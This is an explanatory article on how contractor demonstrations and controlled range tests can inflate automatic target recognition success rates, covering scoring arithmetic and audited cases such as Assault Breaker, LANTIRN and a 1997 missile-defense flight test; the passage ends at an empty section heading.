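# Optimistic target recognition claims from contractor demonstrations and controlled test ranges

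## How a target recognition claim is made and tested

Automatic target recognition (ATR) uses machines to locate and classify military targets in sensor data. The data are usually images from an infrared camera, a television camera, a laser radar or a synthetic aperture radar (SAR). SAR combines radar echoes gathered along a flight path into detailed pictures of the ground. When the machine only points out candidates and a person decides, engineers call it aided target recognition. *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) reviewed US Army laboratory research, most of which was on aided recognition.

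Since the 1980s, developers of target recognition systems have reported high success rates from demonstrations and test ranges. Critics have answered that the tests were easy because the developer knew the range and the targets, the weather was good, and the sensor viewed the vehicles from the same angles as in the data used to build the system. To judge that dispute, readers need to know what the reported percentages measure and who arranges the tests.

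### From image to target list

Dudgeon and Lacoss, in *An Overview of Automatic Target Recognition* (1993), describe the usual design as a pipeline. A simple detector scans the whole image and discards most of it, keeping small patches that might hold a target, such as a cluster of bright pixels. More elaborate algorithms then examine each patch, reject those that hold something else, and label the rest. The simple detector runs first because running the elaborate algorithms over every pixel would take far too much processing.

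Target recognition is hard because targets and their surroundings vary so much. In an infrared image, a tank may be hotter or colder than the ground behind it. It looks different from the side than from the front, and its shape changes as the turret turns and the gun moves up and down. The clutter, meaning everything in the scene that is not a target, may be a meadow, a treeline, a desert or a town. Dudgeon and Lacoss add that collecting realistic data across all this variety is slow and expensive, so developers rarely have as much as they need.

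Detecting a target means reporting something at a place where a target really is. Classifying it means assigning it to a broad group, such as tanks or trucks. Identifying it means naming the type, such as the T-72 tank, or even the individual vehicle. "Recognition" sometimes means a level between classifying and identifying, and sometimes the whole process. These terms have never had settled meanings. In *Definitions and Performance Measures*, the first chapter of his textbook on ATR, the engineer Bruce Schachter recalls a program involving people on foot that counted a person as "identified" once the system had determined that he was carrying a large weapon and not lumber or a farm tool. At the gate of a military base, the same word could mean giving the person's name. A claim of 90 percent identification therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition was used.

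### What the percentages count

Scoring starts from ground truth, the record of which vehicles stood where. A detection criterion settles how close a reported position must come to a real one to count. In Schachter's chapter the probability of detection is then a simple fraction:

P(detection) = correct detections ÷ targets in the ground truth

The detection rate means little on its own, because a machine that reports a target at every pixel scores 100 percent. It must be reported with the false alarm rate, which is the number of reports that match no target divided by a measure of how much the machine searched, such as square kilometers, image frames or hours. Depending on the counting rule, one rock in front of a video camera can produce a single false alarm or thirty a second. Very low rates are also hard to prove. Schachter estimates that to verify a rate of 0.001 false alarms per square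 kilometer, testers would need to know the true contents of an area nearly the size of Connecticut, which he calls unfeasible.

Most recognizers give each candidate a score and report only those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more targets but also produces more false alarms. An advertised detection rate and false alarm rate therefore describe performance at only one threshold, which the developer may have chosen.

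Labeling is measured by the probability of correct classification, which is the number of objects labeled correctly divided by the number classified. At the finest level of labeling, this fraction is called the probability of correct identification. The denominator excludes objects the detector missed. If a range holds 100 vehicles, the detector finds 80, and the classifier identifies 72 of those correctly, the probability of detection is 0.80 and the probability of correct identification is 0.90. A developer can truthfully quote the 90 percent, even though the system has found and correctly identified only 72 of the 100 vehicles. Schachter also points out that a detector set to pass only strong targets makes the classifier's task easier, so a stricter detector can raise the probability of correct identification while finding fewer vehicles.

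Other scoring rules affect the result. Scorers may ignore misses on targets that were out of range, mostly hidden or under camouflage netting. If they give the classifier only objects already known to be targets, the test can't show whether it would mistake a farm tractor for a tank. These rules are acceptable as long as they are reported with the score.

A properly stated recognition claim gives a success rate and the operating conditions under which it holds. Operating conditions are all the factors that may affect how well a recognizer performs. They include the state of the target, the background, the atmosphere, the recognizer's settings, and the depression angle (the angle below the horizontal at which an airborne sensor is pointed at the ground). Schachter warns that engineers use "probability" loosely to mean performance measured on a particular database, which predicts future performance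 only to the extent that future data resemble the data already processed.

Training data are the examples from which the developer builds the recognizer, whether by fitting a neural network or by storing templates. Held-out data are examples kept from the developer for testing. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), teams commonly set aside 10 to 30 percent of a dataset for tests, and may reserve part of that for outside testers. But held-out data from the same collection as the training data share its ground, vehicles and weather. Testing on them will reveal whether a recognizer has memorized its examples, but may not reveal whether it depends on the site. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets a stricter rule for operational testers, whose independent test data must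 stay hidden from developers, share no examples with the other sets, and include cases unlike the training data.

### The development cycle

*Automatic Target Recognition (ATR) Beyond the Year 2000*, a lecture that the missile systems engineer Licata gave to NATO audiences in the spring of 2000, describes the path from algorithm to weapon as usually a loop. It starts when a company hires or promotes an algorithm expert, who writes laboratory software that runs slower than real time. The company often tests this software on synthetic imagery, which allows tight control of the scenario and of the collection geometry, the position and angle from which the sensor views the target. At this stage the developer sets the site, vehicles, weather and flight path in a program.

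Good results create a need for real images, and so for a captive-carry test, in which the seeker stays attached to the aircraft throughout the flight and any launch is only simulated. Licata calls the conditions of such flights "somewhat controlled" but doesn't say who controls them. Schachter partly answers this in describing how field tests come about. Whoever funds the program generally specifies the targets, and someone has to rent the range, the foreign vehicles and the drivers. The test plan should include the site and flight path, and ideally government and industry agree on it beforehand, which means the developer knows both in advance. Although no one controls the weather, someone chooses the dates and can call off a flight.

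If the flight goes well, the developer moves the software into a real-time processor, sometimes one too big for the missile. The site, targets, weather and flight path can stay the same as in earlier tests. The government may then test the system. Its testers have the final say on the range, targets, schedule and flight path, though the developer may have helped plan the test. According to Licata, the most likely outcome is that the algorithm needs changing and the cycle begins again. The number of cycles depends on which missile programs are coming up and how patient the funders are. A success rate can be reported from any stage of this cycle, so a buyer who hears "95 percent in testing" has to ask whether it came from a simulation, a captive flight or a government range.

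Licata, who thought that recently tested systems had not borne out their developers' claims, also wrote out what an advertised probability of acquisition (of finding the intended target) takes for granted:

P(acquisition) = P(target is of a kind the system was designed for) × P(image is good enough) × P(mission planning data are still current) × P(user operates the system correctly)

If each of the four terms is 0.9, their product is 0.66, and the formula has no term for the algorithm's own mistakes. Licata warned that nobody had proved the equality and that the factors depend on one another, so the arithmetic is only a guide. In a demonstration with chosen vehicles, clear air, a recent picture of the site and the company's engineers at the controls, all four terms are close to one. The last term depends on the crew, so if performance falls when soldiers take over, the recognizer may not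 be the cause.

People often quote results from different kinds of test as if they were alike. A demonstration is meant to show that something can work, usually under conditions its developer chose or accepted. A developmental test is meant to find faults and check the system against its specifications. *Title 10* of the U.S. Code defines an operational test as a field test under realistic combat conditions, made to find out whether a weapon is effective and suitable for typical military users. For major programs, another section requires the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to approve the test plan in writing. The contractor's employees may help conduct the test only in jobs they would also do in combat. Contractors may not help set the evaluation criteria, and an assessment based on simulation alone does not count as an operational test.

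This separation dates from the early 1970s, when, according to the National Academies, the Deputy Secretary of Defense told the services to name test commands independent of the developers. Enforcing it requires staff, and the Government Accountability Office's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that staff cuts in 2025 had reduced the Director's capacity for oversight and left the remaining staff with more work than they could handle. Schachter (2020) writes in *Automatic Target Recognition* that self-testing is the norm in research papers, whereas independent and blind tests are the norm for deciding whether a system is fit to deploy.

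### Buyers, sellers and the test plan

Schachter treats a recognizer as a product, which its seller naturally describes in the best possible terms. The buyer, nearly always the government or one of its prime contractors, is responsible for specifying requirements in "excruciating detail" and having the product tested independently.

When several sellers compete, a fair test would give them equal knowledge of the conditions and equal power to negotiate changes, but Schachter thinks perfect fairness is impossible. One developer may make the sensor, and so be able to collect large amounts of data and tune the sensor and recognizer together. Another may have influence over the test site, target set, test plan and performance requirements. A company that builds the aircraft may have worked with its users for years, and some competitors have more time and money to prepare. He also mentions that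 some entrants have already seen the "blind" data, and that some get more attempts than others at the same data. These advantages need not involve fraud. A firm with a say in the site has good reason to propose one where it has flown before, and may sincerely think that is the sensible choice. Schachter also warns that developers can deceive themselves when they settle on a favorite classifier in advance or after limited testing.

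Buyers also distort results, sometimes downward. Some supply test images of vehicles outside the agreed list and then complain that the machine missed obvious targets. In Schachter's typical unfair test, the training data come from night and the test data from day. That is hard on the contractor, but a pilot who may have to fly day or night would want to know the result.

A test can be fair to all competitors without showing how their systems would perform in combat. Schachter calls a test internally valid if no extraneous factor decides the outcome, and externally valid if its results carry over to operations. The threats to external validity he lists include a narrow set of operating conditions, an enemy who changes tactics, and dead bugs on the window in front of an infrared sensor. In a fair contest held on one range during one dry week, every entrant may look good.

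### Four claims to examine

The critics' case is too loose to test as a whole, but it can be split into four claims, each that a particular condition inflated the reported rates. Testing each claim requires evidence that the condition was present in the tests behind those rates, and that the rate falls when the condition is removed. Test plans and audits can establish the first, but the second requires a comparison that changes only that condition. A reported rate is optimistic only if it was also presented as holding beyond the test conditions, so a company that reports 95 percent and states that the figure comes from one desert range in clear weather has not been optimistic.

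The most common complaint is that recognizers do better on ranges from which their developers already had data. A lower detection rate or more false alarms at a new site would confirm this if the vehicles, weather and viewing angles were the same. Steady scores at several sites the developer had never seen would count against it.

"Known targets" can mean a known list of types or, more narrowly, the specific vehicles used in training. To check a claim that a recognizer's performance depended on known targets, testers add other specimens of the same type, altered specimens (with hatches open or fuel drums added), and confusers, which are target-like objects that the recognizer might mistake for targets. The claim holds if correct identifications fall or the recognizer labels confusers as listed targets. It fails if the recognizer identifies unfamiliar specimens as well as familiar ones and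 rejects the confusers.

The effect of favorable weather has to be judged separately for each sensor, because cloud that blocks an infrared seeker's view may hardly affect a radar. Records showing that testers flew only in good weather, together with lower scores in rain, cloud or haze, would support the claim that favorable weather raised a sensor's scores. Similar scores across a full range of weather would refute the claim for that sensor.

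The claim about collection geometry is that the test flights viewed targets from nearly the same depression angles and sides as the training flights. It is the easiest of the four to check, because an experimenter can keep the same vehicles and ground and change only the angle. If the score drops as the angle moves away from the training angles, that confirms the effect, and if the score stays flat, that refutes it.

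Few real tests change only one condition at a time. An operational test may change the site, vehicles, weather, viewing angles and crew together, so a drop in the score supports the critics in general but doesn't show which of the four claims is right. Controlled comparisons can separate the claims. MSTAR, a US radar recognition program of the 1990s, made such comparisons between "standard" operating conditions, which were close to the training data, and "extended" conditions, which were deliberately made different.

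## Why easy test conditions raise a recognition score

An honestly run test can still give a misleading score. The Air Force Scientific Advisory Board, which reviewed the field for the service's leadership, gives an example in its *Report on Automatic Target Recognition* (2005) of a machine that tells boys from girls by height alone. If the boys come from the basketball team and the girls from the gymnastics team, the machine will do much better than it would in an ordinary school. A range test can raise a recognizer's score in the same way.

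### The mix of conditions

An overall score is a weighted average:

score = sum over conditions of (share of trials × accuracy)

A hypothetical recognizer might label 95 percent of targets correctly in easy conditions, 70 percent in medium ones and 40 percent in hard ones.

| Condition (all figures illustrative) | Accuracy | Share of test trials | Share of field encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95% | 90% | 30% |
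| Medium | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Hard | 40% | 0% | 30% |
| Overall score | | 92.5% | 68.5% |

The developer truthfully reports 92.5 percent accuracy, but the user gets 68.5 percent from the same machine. If the developer also publishes the accuracy for each condition, a buyer can recalculate the overall score for a different mix of conditions. The buyer still can't account for the hard conditions, because the test included none.

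The mix of easy and hard conditions affects a recognition score only if accuracy differs between them. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) gives an example from outside the military. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 90.9 percent on one set of reading questions and 55.2 percent on another, figures repeated in *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026). Changing only the proportions of the two kinds of question changed its estimated reliability a great deal. The estimate for Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which performed more evenly, stayed fairly stable. The proportions were assumed because nobody had measured what users ask.

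Radar tests show similar gaps. Novak, Owirka and Netishen (1993), in *Performance of a High-Resolution Polarimetric SAR Automatic Target Recognition System*, described a recognizer built at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory. They trained it on 177 uncamouflaged targets and set its thresholds so that it detected all of them. With the same thresholds, it detected 70 percent of 162 camouflaged targets. They reported the two results separately and said that the perfect score came from training data. A pooled figure would have been about 86 percent, but it would have depended on the mix of targets. At the same detection rates, it would have been 97 percent if 90 percent of the targets were uncamouflaged, and 73 percent if only 10 percent were.

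The mix of vehicle types in a test can also raise the score. Of the camouflaged targets that reached the classifier in Novak and colleagues' test, it correctly labeled 96 percent of armored personnel carriers but only 71 percent of howitzers. A test with fewer howitzers would have produced a higher overall score. Schachter's *Definitions and Performance Measures* points out that the usual formula for correct classification implicitly assumes that the test contains each type in the proportion that matters to the user.

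The *Dataset Definition Standard (DDS)* (2021), a set of recommendations for machine learning data, asks testers to represent operating conditions in the proportions they expect in use. Those proportions are hard to forecast for a weapon because the adversary, as the Advisory Board noted, decides which vehicles appear and how they are deployed and camouflaged. *Principles for Evaluation of AI/ML Model Performance and Robustness* (2021) suggests reporting results for each subset of the data when the proportions are uncertain. It also warns that a test set with too little variety can bias the score in either direction. A test made up mostly of hard cases, for example, would understate what the machine can do.

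### Target density

A detection rate and a false alarm rate can both be accurate and still leave out what a commander most wants to know, which is how likely a reported target is to be real. That depends on how many targets are out there:

share of reports that are true = (P(detection) × targets per km²) ÷ (P(detection) × targets per km² + false alarms per km²)

Suppose a recognizer has a detection probability of 0.9 and produces 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer. With one target per square kilometer, 90 percent of its reports are true. If the same recognizer, with the same advertised rates, searches an area with one target per hundred square kilometers, only about 8 percent of its reports are true, and the operator gets about eleven false alarms for every target detected.

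Test planners have a practical reason to crowd their targets together. According to Schachter's chapter, developers count the cost of air-to-ground data collection by the flight hour. Each target image therefore costs more when the aircraft spends most of its time over empty ground. The Lincoln Laboratory team processed its 339 targets separately from 5 square kilometers of clutter. That is a sound way to measure the two rates, but anyone who simply combined the reports from both sets would be assuming nearly 70 targets per square kilometer.

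Measured false alarm rates could be higher than 0.1 per square kilometer. The Advisory Board cited third-party evaluations of several developers' radar algorithms on data withheld from the developers. The algorithms gave about one false alarm per square kilometer at a detection rate of 0.9 and about 0.02 at a detection rate of 0.5. If there were one target per hundred square kilometers, fewer than 1 percent of reports would be true at the higher detection rate and about 20 percent at the lower. A force searching an area with so few targets might reasonably choose the lower rate, even though it would miss half of them.

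False alarms also slow the search when a single aircraft must stop searching to check each one. By the board's formula, an aircraft that can search 4,000 square kilometers an hour covers only about 520 an hour if there are 0.1 false alarms per square kilometer and each check takes one minute. These values are also illustrative.

### Repeated passes

According to Schachter's chapter, scorers usually count a vehicle that appears in two images as two targets, so fifteen passes over one tank can count as fifteen trials. But if the tank, the ground and the weather stay the same, a recognizer that succeeds on the first pass will probably succeed on the rest.

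Statisticians describe this with a correlation r, which is 0 when the outcomes of two passes are unrelated and 1 when they always agree. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026), a paper on repeated attempts by language models, gives the general result for n trials with the same success probability s and the same correlation between every pair. Each trial adds s(1−s) to the variance of the total number of successes, and each of the n(n−1) ordered pairs adds a further r × s(1−s). Dividing by n² gives the variance of the success rate, which equals the variance from a smaller number of independent trials:

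effective sample size = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With an illustrative correlation of r = 0.8 between passes over the same target area, fifteen passes over one area carry about as much information as 1.2 independent passes. More passes over that area would add little, because the effective sample size can never exceed 1/r, here 1.25. Splitting the fifteen passes evenly among five unrelated areas would provide as much information as about 5.8 independent passes.

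Fifteen passes is realistic, since crews flew that many per mission in operational tests of the Maverick missile, but the correlation of 0.8 is an assumption. Correlation has to be measured, and it is sometimes negligible. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found that it had almost no effect in people's votes comparing chatbots.

The effective sample size also depends on what the tester wants to estimate. In *The Exceedance Design Effect* (2026), the same 1,000 rows were equivalent to about 217 independent observations for estimating a median and 621 for estimating a 95th percentile. Fifteen passes over one valley may be a good measure of how the recognizer performs there, but they are a poor measure of how it will perform in the next valley, which is usually what the buyer wants to know.

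### Small samples

Even when trials are independent, a handful of them can't establish a high success rate. If a weapon's true hit rate is R, the chance that it hits five times in five shots is R⁵. The one-sided 95 percent lower bound is the value of R that makes this chance 5 percent:

R = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55

All five shots hit in this illustrative test, but the data can't exclude a true hit rate as low as just over 50 percent. The true rate may also be 99 percent. If one of the five shots had missed, this lower bound would drop to about 34 percent. Raising it to 90 percent would take 29 hits in a row.

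In *Reliability-Confidence Combinations for Small-Sample Tests of Aerospace Ordnance Items*, Benedict (1968) considered devices that are expensive, have no track record and can be fired only once. For five successes in five tests, his table gives 92 percent confidence that reliability is at least 60 percent, and 97 percent confidence that it is at least 50 percent. He also tried assuming that all failure rates are equally likely before the test. This changes the exponent from 5 to 6 and raises the lower bound on reliability at 95 percent confidence to about 61 percent, so the choice of method makes only a modest difference.

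*Binomial Distribution* (Collins, 2010), a guide for Army statisticians, gives the example of a client with three successes in six trials. The estimated success rate is 50 percent, but the 90 percent confidence interval runs from 15 to 85 percent. The guide's formulas require independent trials under identical conditions. Five shots at the same tank on one afternoon may not be independent, and if they aren't, even the 55 percent bound is too high for other targets. A developer could narrow the interval by adding fifty earlier shots from a familiar range, but only by assuming that the change of range makes no difference, which is in dispute.

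False alarm rates have the same weakness. The Lincoln Laboratory recognizer's final rate was about 0.3 per square kilometer over 5 square kilometers, or only one or two false alarms. If there were two, and they occurred independently, the 95 percent interval for the true rate would be about 0.05 to 1.4 per square kilometer.

### Choosing the best version

Developers rarely test only one version of an algorithm. Suppose a company has ten versions, each truly 70 percent accurate, and tries them all on 20 independent targets. A typical version gets 14 right, but the best of the ten, through luck, gets 17 right on average, a score of 85 percent. About three times in ten, the best version scores 90 percent or more. If the company then tests that version on new targets, its expected score is 70 percent.

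The calculation assumes that the ten versions make their mistakes independently. Nearly identical versions will fail on the same targets, so choosing among them inflates the score less. A larger test also reduces the inflation, and with 200 targets the best of ten would average about 75 percent.

Novak and colleagues tried five ways of preparing the stored images that their classifier compared with targets. They reported results for the one that did best overall, and disclosed this choice. It is impossible to tell without new data how much of that method's advantage was luck. Schachter listed repeated attempts at the same "blind" test among the unfair advantages in competitions. Such attempts raise scores in the same way, even if no competitor ever sees the answers.

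### Vehicles missing from the list

Testing only on a fixed list of known targets, which engineers call a closed set, can completely hide a classifier's tendency to mistake other objects for targets. Many classifiers compare an object with stored examples of each listed type and pick the closest match. If the list holds twelve military vehicles, such a classifier will label a bus as one of the twelve unless it can also reject objects that match none of them. If the test contains only the twelve listed types, a classifier that would reject the bus can get the same score as one that would label it a missile launcher.

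Dudgeon (1998) observes in *ATR Performance Modeling and Estimation* that in most real situations a recognizer will meet objects that are not in its database. A rule for rejecting them can also reject real targets. The Lincoln Laboratory classifier rejected any object whose best match scored below 0.7. It rejected 86 percent of the clutter objects that reached it and labeled the other 14 percent as armored personnel carriers, but it also rejected 16 percent of the camouflaged howitzers. A closed test includes only objects in the database, so a low threshold carries no penalty, and a developer who tunes the machine on such a test has good reason to lower it.

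Confusers in the test set would expose the problem, but many testers leave them out. *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, found that the vast majority of papers using the MSTAR images omit the decoy object that comes with them. The Advisory Board complained in 2005 that most development and testing did not explore how well recognizers reject non-targets.

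The evaluations it cited tested this with 12 listed targets and 15 confuser vehicles. At a detection rate of 0.9, the algorithms correctly named the type of 85 percent of the targets they detected. They also declared half of the non-targets to be targets, including 90 percent of those about the size of a target. On an illustrative road with 10 listed vehicles and 90 others of similar size, algorithms with those rates would find 9 of the listed vehicles and name 7 or 8 of them correctly, but would also report 81 of the others as targets. Fewer than one in ten of the 90 reports would have the right label, despite the identification score of 85 percent on listed vehicles.

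A closed list of targets is sometimes defensible. Schachter considers it reasonable to tell developers which targets to expect, since forces in the field will have intelligence about the enemy. But a list of enemy vehicles doesn't cover the civilian and allied traffic that may be on the same road.

### The limits of the arithmetic

These calculations don't show how large the effects were in any real program. Estimating that would require the shares of easy and hard trials, the accuracy in each condition, the correlation between passes, and the number of versions the developer tried and dropped. Test records may supply some of these, but they can't supply the accuracy in conditions that nobody tested.

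A user also cannot determine a recognition system's accuracy just by watching it operate. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) explains that a detector's outputs on unlabeled field data do not generally determine its true performance, and that its average confidence may exceed its actual accuracy. Someone has to establish what was actually on the ground, which researchers can do in controlled experiments such as those that removed viewing angles or library entries from the MSTAR images. For a weapon program, that evidence has to come from the test records.

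## Contractor demonstrations that auditors examined

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, has examined several American weapons meant to recognize targets by themselves. The public record is detailed enough to compare claims with testing for two programs, the Assault Breaker anti-tank missile and a missile defense sensor flown in 1997, but not for a third, the LANTIRN night-attack pod.

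### Assault Breaker

In the late 1970s NATO planners worried about the Warsaw Pact tank divisions that would wait far behind the front, ready to exploit a breakthrough. Apart from nuclear weapons, only piloted aircraft could attack those divisions, and they had to fly through enemy air defenses. In 1978 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the Pentagon's research arm, began Assault Breaker to try another way. An airborne radar called Pave Mover would find moving columns while staying behind NATO's lines. A ground station would turn the radar data into targets, and a commander would order a missile launch. The radar would track both the missile and the column and send the missile course corrections. Above the column, the missile would release about twenty submunitions, small weapons that each had to find and attack a vehicle without further help.

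The submunitions had to recognize tanks. *Transformation and Transition* (Van Atta, Cook and colleagues, 2003), a history that the Institute for Defense Analyses wrote for DARPA, describes two designs. General Dynamics built a submunition that glided several hundred meters above the ground while its seeker scanned a strip 500 to 1,000 meters wide. When the seeker detected an object with the characteristics of a tank, the submunition steered into it. Avco's Skeet was cheaper and searched a much smaller area. It used an infrared sensor to scan for a vehicle as it fell, and fired a metal slug into the target from about 100 meters away.

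Defense officials believed that Assault Breaker could destroy enough vehicles in a few hours to keep the reinforcements from exploiting a breakthrough. They had no test of the whole system to support that forecast. Robert Fossum, the DARPA director who approved the program, privately thought the system was "fragile" because it linked many parts that nobody had proved in combat.

GAO's *Decisions To Be Made In Charting Future Of DOD's Assault Breaker* (1981) reviewed the test plan before the main series of missile flights. DARPA directed the work, and Army and Air Force developers carried out the tests. The original schedule set the decision on full-scale development for late 1981, when the demonstration of the ground-launched missile was due to end. The auditors found that this schedule left time for only limited testing of the riskiest parts, including the radar, the submunitions and their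 seekers. DARPA planned to simulate the command and communications links. The radar could not tell armored vehicles from less valuable ones, and the planned tests did not require it to.

Some of the sharpest criticism GAO collected came from the military. A May 1980 Army study called the test conditions benign. Another study, for the Army's missile command, concluded that the planned seeker tests would not represent the terrain, climate or enemy countermeasures of a real battlefield. A former head of the Pentagon's committee on seekers shared this concern.

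Because of a tight deadline, GAO did not ask for an official reply, but it discussed the draft with senior officials. They thought GAO's proposal for a permanent management office was premature. They were already considering delaying full-scale development by about two years to allow more time to prove the concept feasible, and they said a shortage of money had kept some tests and analyses from starting.

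The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* counts 14 flights in 1981 and 1982, ten with a missile derived from the Patriot and four with one derived from the Lance. *Technology Issues*, a chapter in a 1987 report by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, breaks the results down by function:

| Function | Flights that tested it | Fully successful |
|---|---|---|
| Missile launches | 14 | 14 |
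| Radar finds the target | 6 | 4 |
| Missile releases submunitions | 13 | 9 |
| Submunitions descend properly | 10 | 2 |
| Submunitions find a target and lock on | 5 | 3 |
| Submunitions hit a single target | 5 | 2 |
| Submunitions hit several targets | 3 | 1 |
| Submunitions hit a moving target | 0 | not tested |

The best result came at the end, when five General Dynamics submunitions hit five stationary tanks, one each, at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico, according to Van Atta and colleagues. A ground radar substituted for the airborne one. Avco's Skeets hit nothing in the final tests.

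A report of five hits from five submunitions would have been true, but it would have omitted that only two of the five flights that tried to hit a target succeeded and that no flight attempted to hit moving tanks, which the weapon was meant to stop. Pooling all the flights could understate the weapon's performance, because engineers were correcting faults during the tests and the last flight may have tested a better weapon. Even so, five shots at one pattern of parked tanks are too few to establish a high hit rate.

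The Office of Technology Assessment found in *Technology Issues* that the successful demonstrations of Assault Breaker's submunitions and of later prototypes took place in clear weather, against backgrounds with little clutter. The targets' heat signatures had been enhanced, making them easier for infrared seekers to find. The office added that Soviet vehicles were generally harder to detect than American ones, and that fog, rain and vegetation were more common on likely European battlefields than on American ranges. The flights don't show how much the favorable conditions helped, because nobody repeated the five-tank test in fog or with tanks at their normal temperature.

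Officials' claims about the flights were more modest than the early forecast. General Donald Keith, who headed Army research and development, told Congress that the submunitions were only at the technology demonstration stage. Even if they worked, he said, engineers would still have to shrink the sensor and warhead to fit inside the missile. Van Atta and colleagues report general agreement that the program had demonstrated the main technical features of the concept, and the Office of Technology Assessment also accepted that the basic technology was feasible. One good flight can support a claim of feasibility but not an estimate of how many tanks the weapon would destroy in Germany.

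Accounts differ on why the Pentagon never fielded the complete system. The *Directory of U.S. Military Rockets and Missiles* attributes the program's end in late 1982 to high costs and limited success. Van Atta and colleagues write that the transition to a working system "largely failed", and they give more weight to the difficulty that the Army and Air Force would have had to operate the weapon jointly. Both services also preferred to spend their money on tanks, helicopters and fighters.

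Parts of Assault Breaker reached the field. Pave Mover led to JSTARS, a radar aircraft that tracked Iraqi vehicles in the 1991 Gulf War. The Army fired 32 of its new ATACMS missiles in that war, but they carried bomblets for soft targets, not tank-seeking weapons. The Air Force needed about fifteen years to field a descendant of the Skeet. The Army received a tank-seeking submunition called BAT only in 2002, in limited numbers, and in 2003 it canceled the ATACMS version that carried BAT. The parts that had to recognize tanks on their own were slow to reach the field, but recognition may not have been the main obstacle. BAT's delays came from a change of missile and trouble with three components, only one of which was the infrared seeker.

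### The recognizer missing from LANTIRN

LANTIRN (Low-Altitude Navigation and Targeting Infrared for Night) was a pair of pods that let Air Force fighters attack in the dark. One pod helped the pilot fly low. The other held an infrared camera, a laser for guiding bombs, and a tracker that kept the camera on a target. Martin Marietta was the prime contractor.

The Air Force also planned to put an automatic recognizer in the targeting pod. According to Air Power Australia's *TE Assault Breaker*, a dedicated computer would capture a single frame from the infrared camera and count the pixels at each brightness level. If the counts formed two peaks, one for the background and one for warmer objects, the computer would set a threshold between them and keep the warmer areas. It would then check whether the edges of each area had the right change in brightness, label the area as a tank, an armored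 vehicle or a truck, and usually rank the targets in that order. Without the recognizer, the crew could cue and launch only one missile at a time.

The method relies on a difference in brightness between vehicle and ground. A parked tank that had cooled to the temperature of the soil might not produce a separate peak, so a demonstration with recently driven vehicles on cool ground would favor the method. The description includes no recognition rate and no account of a demonstration, so there is no claimed performance to compare with a test.

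GAO's *The Air Force LANTIRN Program Must Surmount Some Formidable Difficulties* (1982) raised doubts about the whole program. Costs had grown considerably, and technical problems had led the Air Force to extend development and flight testing by more than a year. The auditors did not attribute these difficulties to the recognizer. They urged Congress to consider the latest cost-effectiveness studies before providing more money and, if the studies were unfavorable, to end the program or have the Air Force look at alternatives.

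By January 1987 the targeting pod was in low-rate production after its first operational test. It had space and electrical fittings for a recognizer "yet to be incorporated", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Fighting Around the Clock* (1987). The Air Force had asked for better performance from the camera's wide field of view and from the automatic tracker, and the program's director said engineers had corrected those problems. The article does not explain why the recognizer was missing.

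The 1982 audit and the 1987 article establish only that the Air Force planned an automatic recognizer and put the pod into production without one. They are not evidence that anyone exaggerated the recognizer's accuracy. The recognizer may have failed, which would explain the empty space, but the Air Force could also have postponed it to save money, to protect a late schedule, or to wait for a faster computer. Choosing among these explanations would require the recognizer's own test results or the order that deferred it.

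### How TRW's software was to find a warhead

The missile defense dispute concerned target recognition in space. An exoatmospheric kill vehicle is the part of an interceptor that destroys an enemy warhead above the atmosphere by colliding with it. The warhead may travel among balloons and other decoys, so the vehicle must identify which object to hit. In the 1990s Rockwell and Hughes were competing to build this vehicle for the Pentagon, and Rockwell hired TRW to write the software that would pick out the warhead. Parts of Rockwell became Boeing North American in December 1996, and Hughes later became part of Raytheon.

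GAO released two reports titled *Missile Defense* on the same day in 2002. One examined fraud allegations by Nira Schwartz, a former TRW engineer, and the other examined allegations by Theodore Postol, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The reports give the same facts about the flight test that both critics criticized.

The sensor measured the infrared energy from each object over tens of seconds. TRW's software extracted a few numerical features from each object's signal and compared them with the features that TRW expected a warhead and each kind of decoy to show at the same point in the flight. TRW had produced this reference data from 1,000 simulations. The software then ranked the objects by how likely each was to be the warhead.

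The software therefore depended unusually heavily on known targets. To prepare good reference data, TRW had to know the characteristics of the objects, the angle and distance from which the sensor would see them, and the timing of the encounter. A recognizer for ground vehicles may have training images from several angles and distances, but TRW's software needed a forecast of the particular encounter, and an enemy would have good reason to make that forecast wrong.

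### The flight of June 1997

The Pentagon's National Missile Defense Joint Program Office conducted Integrated Flight Test 1A in June 1997. A rocket carried Boeing's sensor into space to observe a mock warhead and eight decoys, five of them balloons. Officials described the flight as an early experiment to learn whether the sensor worked in space, could detect small differences in infrared energy and was accurately calibrated, and to collect data for later analysis. They did not intend to show that the sensor met its requirements or to award a contract based on the result. Just before the flight, program officials added a test of TRW's software because the opportunity was good, although the tools for the analysis did not yet exist.

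Boeing and the program office knew before the launch that the sensor's cooling mechanism and power supply had problems. Boeing had set its own numerical requirements for the flight but decided in advance not to judge the sensor by most of them. During the flight, an obstruction in the gas flow kept the detectors 20 to 30 percent hotter than intended, and electrical noise from the power supply looked like targets. The false alarm rate was more than 200 times Boeing's limit.

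The auditors doubted that such a warm sensor could collect any usable signals, so GAO hired specialists at Utah State University to investigate. The specialists found that the heat had shortened the sensor's detection distance by only about 7 percent and that the power supply had caused most of the false alarms. They judged the damage to be moderate, but that judgment did not cover the software's ability to pick out the warhead. That ability depends on how precisely the sensor measures infrared energy, and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory had found large errors in the sensor's measurements.

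The false alarms harmed the reported result less than they might have harmed an interception. The automatic tracker was not ready, so a Boeing engineer tracked the objects through the data by hand after the flight. The reported success therefore included some human work, because TRW's software analyzed signals that the engineer had already assigned to the right objects. A kill vehicle would have to assign the signals itself within seconds, and the auditors noted that so many false alarms could overwhelm its tracking software.

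### What the contractors reported

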